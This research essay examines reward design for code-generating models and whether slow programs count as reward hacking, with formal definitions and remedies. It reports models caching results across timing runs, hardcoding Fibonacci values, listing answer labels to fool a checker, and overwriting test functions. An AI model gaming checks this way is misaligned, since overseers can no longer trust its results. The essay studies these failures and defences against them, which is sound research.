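| Failed a test | 72.00% | 38.33% |

The number of problems with very slow solutions rose from 1 to 22. This may be partly because the model now solves many more problems. But an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed about as often (39.33%), and only 0.67% of its solutions were slower than every human solution.

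The speed score may partly explain the slow programs, because it depends on relative improvement. Cutting a program's time from 20 seconds to 10 earns as much as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1. If every human solution takes less than a second, the 10-second program is still slower than all of them despite its good speed score. Du and colleagues instead attribute the slow programs to the model exploring a wider range of solutions.

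A reward that sums several scores can also limit the speed score to correct programs. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) added seven scores. Passing all tests had the largest weight (0.60), and speed had a weight of 0.20 but counted only for programs that passed. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on this reward with ordinary GRPO barely changed its results. The share of 228 LeetCode problems it solved rose from 14.9% to 15.8%, and the share of its correct programs that beat a reference solution stayed at about 44%.

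They then changed how GRPO scales the credit. Suppose all attempts at a problem pass and differ only in speed, with half scoring 0.02 higher than the rest. Before scaling, the credits are +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. GRPO divides the credits by the standard deviation, which makes them +1 and −1, so a tiny difference in time, perhaps just noise, has as much effect as the difference between right and wrong. CorrGRPO instead divides by a number that depends on how the scores correlate, not on their size. Here that number is 1, so the credits stay at +0.01 and −0.01. Chambon and colleagues omit the division, partly for the same reason.

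With the new scaling, the same sum of scores gave better results on both measures. The model solved 24.1% of the problems, and 51.4% of its correct programs beat the reference. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training raised the solve rate from 3.1% to 8.8% while the share of correct programs that beat the reference fell from 59% to 47%. That drop is weak evidence because the shares come from only about 7 and 20 correct programs.

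*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged reward in which every correct program scores higher than every incorrect one. Each task comes with a simple baseline program and a faster one written by an expert. The reward depends on how far a program gets and, if it is correct, on how much of the speed gap between the baseline and the expert's program it closes.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
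| No program in the output | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct, but no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
| Correct, and closes a share s of the gap | s + 0.16 |
| Correct, and at least as fast as the expert's program | 1.26 |

If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 seconds and the model's program takes 4 seconds, then s = (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The reward is then 0.91. The first four rows are a form of partial credit.

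Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 other tasks. "Slow" here means no faster than the baseline.

| Training | Correct | Slow, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 15.0% |

With correctness-only training, 56 of 153 correct programs (37%) were slow, compared with 25 of 167 (15%) with RLPF. This reduction looks reliable, because every reward in the study that included speed lowered the share of correct programs that were slow to between 15% and 22%.

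The gain in correctness is less certain. It amounts to 14 of 306 tasks, from one training run each. When the researchers removed any single part of the reward, such as the 0.16 bonus for beating the baseline, correctness fell to about 40%, well below the 50% from rewarding correctness alone. It is hard to see why a small speed bonus would matter so much for correctness, so much of the variation may be chance. Jing and colleagues also say their results can't establish that each part is necessary.

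On a separate benchmark, the RLPF model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved, and correctness hardly changed. The large reduction in slow programs therefore carried over only weakly to other tasks.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Another way to deal with timing noise is to count the processor instructions that a program executes, because other work on the machine hardly affects the count. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Alibaba's Qwen team based its reward on this number. It compares each correct program with the other correct attempts at the same problem, so it needs no human solutions. If the slowest correct attempt uses N_max instructions, a correct program that uses N gets

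R = 1 + ln(N_max/N),

as long as the fastest attempt's reward stays at or below 2. If it would go higher, the team scales the rewards down so that the fastest gets exactly 2. A program that fails a test gets 0. For three correct programs with 4, 3 and 2 billion instructions, the rewards are 1, 1.29 and 1.69. Even the slowest correct program stays a full point ahead of a wrong one, as in the two-gate design.

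The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 coding model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to prefer the better program in each pair; 90% of the pairs contrasted a correct program with an incorrect one, and 10% contrasted a fast program with a slow one. The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward above. Averaged over two benchmarks, the solve rate rose from 77.4% to 87.6%, and a speed score based on comparisons with other solutions rose from 76.2 to 83.9.

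Those gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't show how much correctness was lost by adding the speed reward instead of training for correctness alone. The closest comparison is a model trained only on pairs of right and wrong programs, without reinforcement learning. It solved 87.2% of problems on one benchmark and 87.1% on the other, while the two-stage model solved 84.3% and 90.8%. The two-stage model had higher speed scores on both benchmarks but was less often correct on the first.

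Programs that are fast only under test conditions can also score well on instruction counts. The team's software ran each program several times and averaged the results. In one case, the model added a cache that stored the answer from the first run, so later runs needed almost no work. In another, it replaced the calculation of Fibonacci numbers with a list of the first 30 or so, which passed the tests quickly but would fail on any larger input.

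## Whether writing slow programs counts as exploiting the reward

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Zheng and colleagues described their trained models as points on a frontier between two kinds of failure, each a different and potentially useful compromise. In the revised version, from November, they described the trade-off as a controlled case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

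The revision also proposes training one model with a loose reward to amplify the unwanted behaviour and another with a strict reward, then extrapolating past the second model to suppress the behaviour further. This remedy treats slow programs as the fault to remove and wrong answers as a side effect, whereas the first version treated neither failure as worse.

### The argument and its premises

The case for calling this reward hacking runs as follows:

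1. The people who set the problems intended the programs to be fast.
2. A loose reward does not test for this, because it runs programs only on small inputs.
3. Models trained with a loose reward write more slow programs than models trained with a strict one.
4. The loosely trained models therefore exploit the reward.

The first premise is easy to accept. Zheng and colleagues print a training example whose prompt gives a two-second limit and as many as 100,000 boxes of candy to count, so the problem's requirements were in the model's input.

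The second is nearly true. Even the loosest reward catches extremely slow programs, since 40 small numbers fit in 100 characters and a program that tries every subset of them needs about 10^12 steps. It does not catch moderately slow programs, such as those that compare all pairs.

The controlled runs establish the third premise. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "exploit" means.

### A formal definition

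Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_1(π) and J_2(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

Going from policy π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. Usually the first is the proxy reward used in training, and the second is the true reward, which measures what the designers want. Here the proxy is the share of programs that pass the small tests, and the true reward is the share that pass all the tests.

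The earlier example of ideal training, with its three kinds of program, meets the definition.

| Policy | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Loose reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| After loose training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| After strict training | 43% | 14% | 43% | 57% | 43% |

Going from the strict policy to the loose one raises the loose reward by 10 points and lowers the true reward by 10.

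A reward can be incomplete without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms. If its reward covers only two of them, no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while having less true value. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much.

But this holds only for a limited set of policies. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the set includes every policy that chooses at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one is constant. Almost any imperfect test suite is then hackable, so the definition is of little use for judging a particular training run. It becomes more informative when applied only to the models that training produced.

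### No measured loss of true reward

The best objection to the argument comes from applying the definition to those models. The loosely and strictly trained models had nearly the same solve rate on the full benchmark. The loosely trained ones presumably score higher on small tests alone, since more of their programs fail only on large inputs. So the proxy went up while the true reward stayed about the same, which Skalse and colleagues explicitly allow for an unhackable pair. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise describes the signature of reward hacking as a rising reward with declining performance on the intended task, and no decline has shown up in this comparison.

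*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses an even stricter definition, which compares the trained model with the one it started from. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, as the loose reward does in the table above (correlation 0.61). Optimising the proxy must then leave the true reward lower than it was at the start, which here would mean that the model solves fewer problems after loose training than before. In the table, loose training raises the true reward from 20% to 33%, so it is not hacking by this definition, although the same numbers satisfy the other one.

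The objection depends on how well LiveCodeBench measures the true reward, because its tests probably count some slow programs as correct, such as the loosely trained model's simulation for Falling Bars.

Suppose the tests catch only four in five of the programs that are too slow. The loosely trained models time out on 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, so another 4.3% of attempts would be slow programs that count as correct. The strictly trained models time out on 8.7%, so another 2.2% would. Counting these programs as failures would lower the loosely trained models' solve rate on hard problems by about 2 points relative to the strictly trained models'. Nobody has measured this loss, but it would be modest under this assumption.

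### Adding slow programs or failing to remove them

Comparing the loose and strict models also doesn't show which of them changed. Loose training might add slow programs, or it might only preserve the ones the starting model already wrote, while strict training removes them. "Exploit" would be a poor word for the second case.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds the same disagreement in research on reward hacking in general. Some work holds that models inherit any hacking from the base model and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is robust to the verifier's mistakes. Other work holds that reinforcement learning amplifies the hacking.

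The early checkpoints show that the six runs were nearly alike at step 400 and diverged later in training. They could have diverged because timeouts rose in some runs, fell in others, or fell in all of them at different rates. Finding out which happened would require comparing each run's later timeouts with its own count at step 400.

In pure reasoning, the final timeout counts are consistent with loose rewards mostly failing to remove slow programs, rather than adding them. If looser rewards added slow programs, the loosest should have led to the most timeouts, but the four loosest led to similar numbers. The counts did not level off this way in tool use or agentic coding.

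Two experiments with DeepMind's CodeContests, whose small tests make the reward loose, found an increase in slow programs during training. One was Gehring and colleagues' work on revising programs after feedback. The other was Chambon and colleagues' run with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the share of attempts that were correct but in the slower half rose from 27.0% to 33.7%.

Even an increase in timeouts can be a kind of progress. In both experiments, wrong answers became rarer or correct programs became more common. If a model stops making a logical error but still writes a slow program, the verdict changes from wrong answer to timeout. The model has then learned part of the task, and the loose reward has reinforced that part.

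### Why amplification might be enough

Someone who calls this reward hacking can reply that the term doesn't require a measured loss. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines it more broadly, as optimising a proxy in a way that leads to behaviour that diverges from the intended objective. On this definition, slow programs count even if the solve rate stays level, because the problem setters wanted fast programs and the loose reward made slow ones more common than the strict reward did. The loss may also appear only later, when someone runs the program on more data than any benchmark includes.

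Without a further condition, this reply would also count wrong answers as exploitation, since strict training makes them more common and nobody intended them. Exploitation in this broad sense therefore requires that the unwanted behaviour itself earns the reward. Slow programs meet this condition because they earn full marks under the loose reward. Wrong answers earn nothing under the strict reward, so they don't meet it unless the tests miss the error.

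The transcripts add little evidence that the loosely trained model knowingly exploited the reward. It submitted a palindrome program that it had seen time out, but the strictly trained model did much the same with a wrong program for Falling Bars. A failed submission scores 0, the same as no submission, so both models had a reason to submit whatever they had.

Whether a slow program exploits the reward also depends on what the model would have written instead. A model is taking a shortcut if it could write the sorting program but writes the all-pairs loop because it earns the same reward, but not if the slow program is the best it can do and it would otherwise have written something wrong. Removing the reward for slow programs left the solve rate flat overall, which suggests that slow programs often replace wrong ones.

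### Models that game the checker

Other cases of reward hacking are clearer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answer for each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". A checker that only compares labels accepts such a list. The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule.

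OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, produced these lists, while the models without such training produced none. There were 458 lists in the ten harder levels and 40 in the ten easier ones, and some were disguised as rules. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker, much as Zheng and colleagues varied only the tests. The gap between the weak and strong checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept widening for the model trained with the weak checker, but stayed near zero for the other.

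*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, trains a small Qwen 3 model on LeetCode problems and lets it overwrite the function that runs the tests. The model discovered this loophole within about 100 training steps. In some runs it later gave fewer correct answers as it came to rely on the loophole, so its reward no longer reflected its true performance.

| Behaviour | Early in training | Loose checker | Strict checker |
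|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests | 0.09% of answers before training | About 79% | About 0% |
| Listing labels instead of a rule | No gap between the two scores | A growing gap | Gap near zero |
| Slow programs on hard problems | Runs nearly alike at step 400 | 17.3% of attempts | 8.7% of attempts |

Researchers sometimes separate tampering with the reward mechanism from gaming, which satisfies the reward as written but violates its intent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists them as different categories, while Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Overwriting the tests is tampering, and listing labels is gaming. Writing slow programs is at most a mild form of gaming, because the all-pairs program does find the smallest difference, whereas a list of labels contains no rule and an overwritten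 test can hide a program that does nothing.

Strict checking nearly eliminates the two clear hacks but only halves the rate of slow programs, and wrong answers replace many of the slow programs that disappear. This suggests that much of the slowness comes from the difficulty of the problems and not just from a gap in the reward.

### Which failure costs the user more

A contest gives no points for a timeout or a wrong answer, but the two affect someone who uses the program differently. When a program times out, the user can see that there is no answer and knows to wait, rent a faster machine or ask for a better program. Waiting sometimes works, since about three in ten of the timed-out programs passed every test when given 100 times as long. A wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, and more computing time won't fix it.

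Suppose a failure the user notices does 1 unit of harm and an unnoticed wrong answer does 100. If one wrong answer in ten goes unnoticed, the average wrong answer does 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 units of harm, compared with 1 for a timeout. Removing timeouts would then be worthwhile only if more than nine in ten of them became correct solutions rather than wrong answers. If only one wrong answer in a hundred goes unnoticed, the average harm is 1.99, and about half of the timeouts would have to become correct solutions.

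A slow but correct program can also help find bugs in a fast one. Given the list 5, 1, 6, a program that compares neighbours without first sorting the list prints 4, while the all-pairs program prints the correct answer, 1. Running both on many short lists would soon reveal the error.

A slow program is not always easier to detect or less harmful than an incorrect one. It may pass every trial on small inputs and fail months later, when the data has grown. Some wrong answers are obvious, and crashes, which count as correctness failures here, are as easy to notice as timeouts. If answers are easy to check, as when a program must find a factor of a large number, a wrong one does little harm and a program that never finishes is the bigger problem. And if a program must respond within a fixed time, as in controlling a machine, a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one.

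### The remedy as a safety method

Extrapolating past the strict model suppresses slow programs, and the solve rate stays nearly flat up to about α = 1.5. *Steering RL Training* counts an intervention as successful if the model hacks no more than one trained without the loophole and solves at least as many problems. Moderate extrapolation roughly meets that standard when compared with the strict model. But the standard doesn't measure how the model fails on the remaining problems, where extrapolation replaces timeouts with wrong answers. For a user who can't check the answers, this may make the model less safe.

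With perfect detection, the remedies in that benchmark did not show this drawback. Penalizing every detected hack reduced hacking to about 0%, and excluding hacked answers from training reduced it to 0.9%. Both led to better coding performance than training without the loophole. With a 90% accurate detector, the penalty still left hacking at about 15% on average, and less accurate detectors tended to harm coding performance.

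Extrapolation requires no detector during training, but the second model must be trained with a strict reward, so someone must already have tests that expose the behaviour. That second training run takes about 11,000 GPU hours for the larger model in pure reasoning. Compared with using the strict model alone, extrapolation can further suppress behaviour that remains after strict training. Strict training leaves almost no test overwriting to suppress, but it leaves many slow programs, and removing more of them leads to more wrong answers.

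The method might be more useful for a hack that the best available tests catch only some of the time, as long as suppressing it doesn't encourage another failure. Zheng and colleagues tested only competitive programming, and note that other kinds of task would first need a similar scale from loose to strict, such as the strength of a test suite.

For slow programs, the share of attempts that pass the public example tests but give a wrong answer on a hidden test would be a better safety measure than the number of timeouts. Users are most likely to miss these wrong answers. Counting them at each value of α would show how much of the increase in wrong answers is dangerous and how much a quick check would catch.
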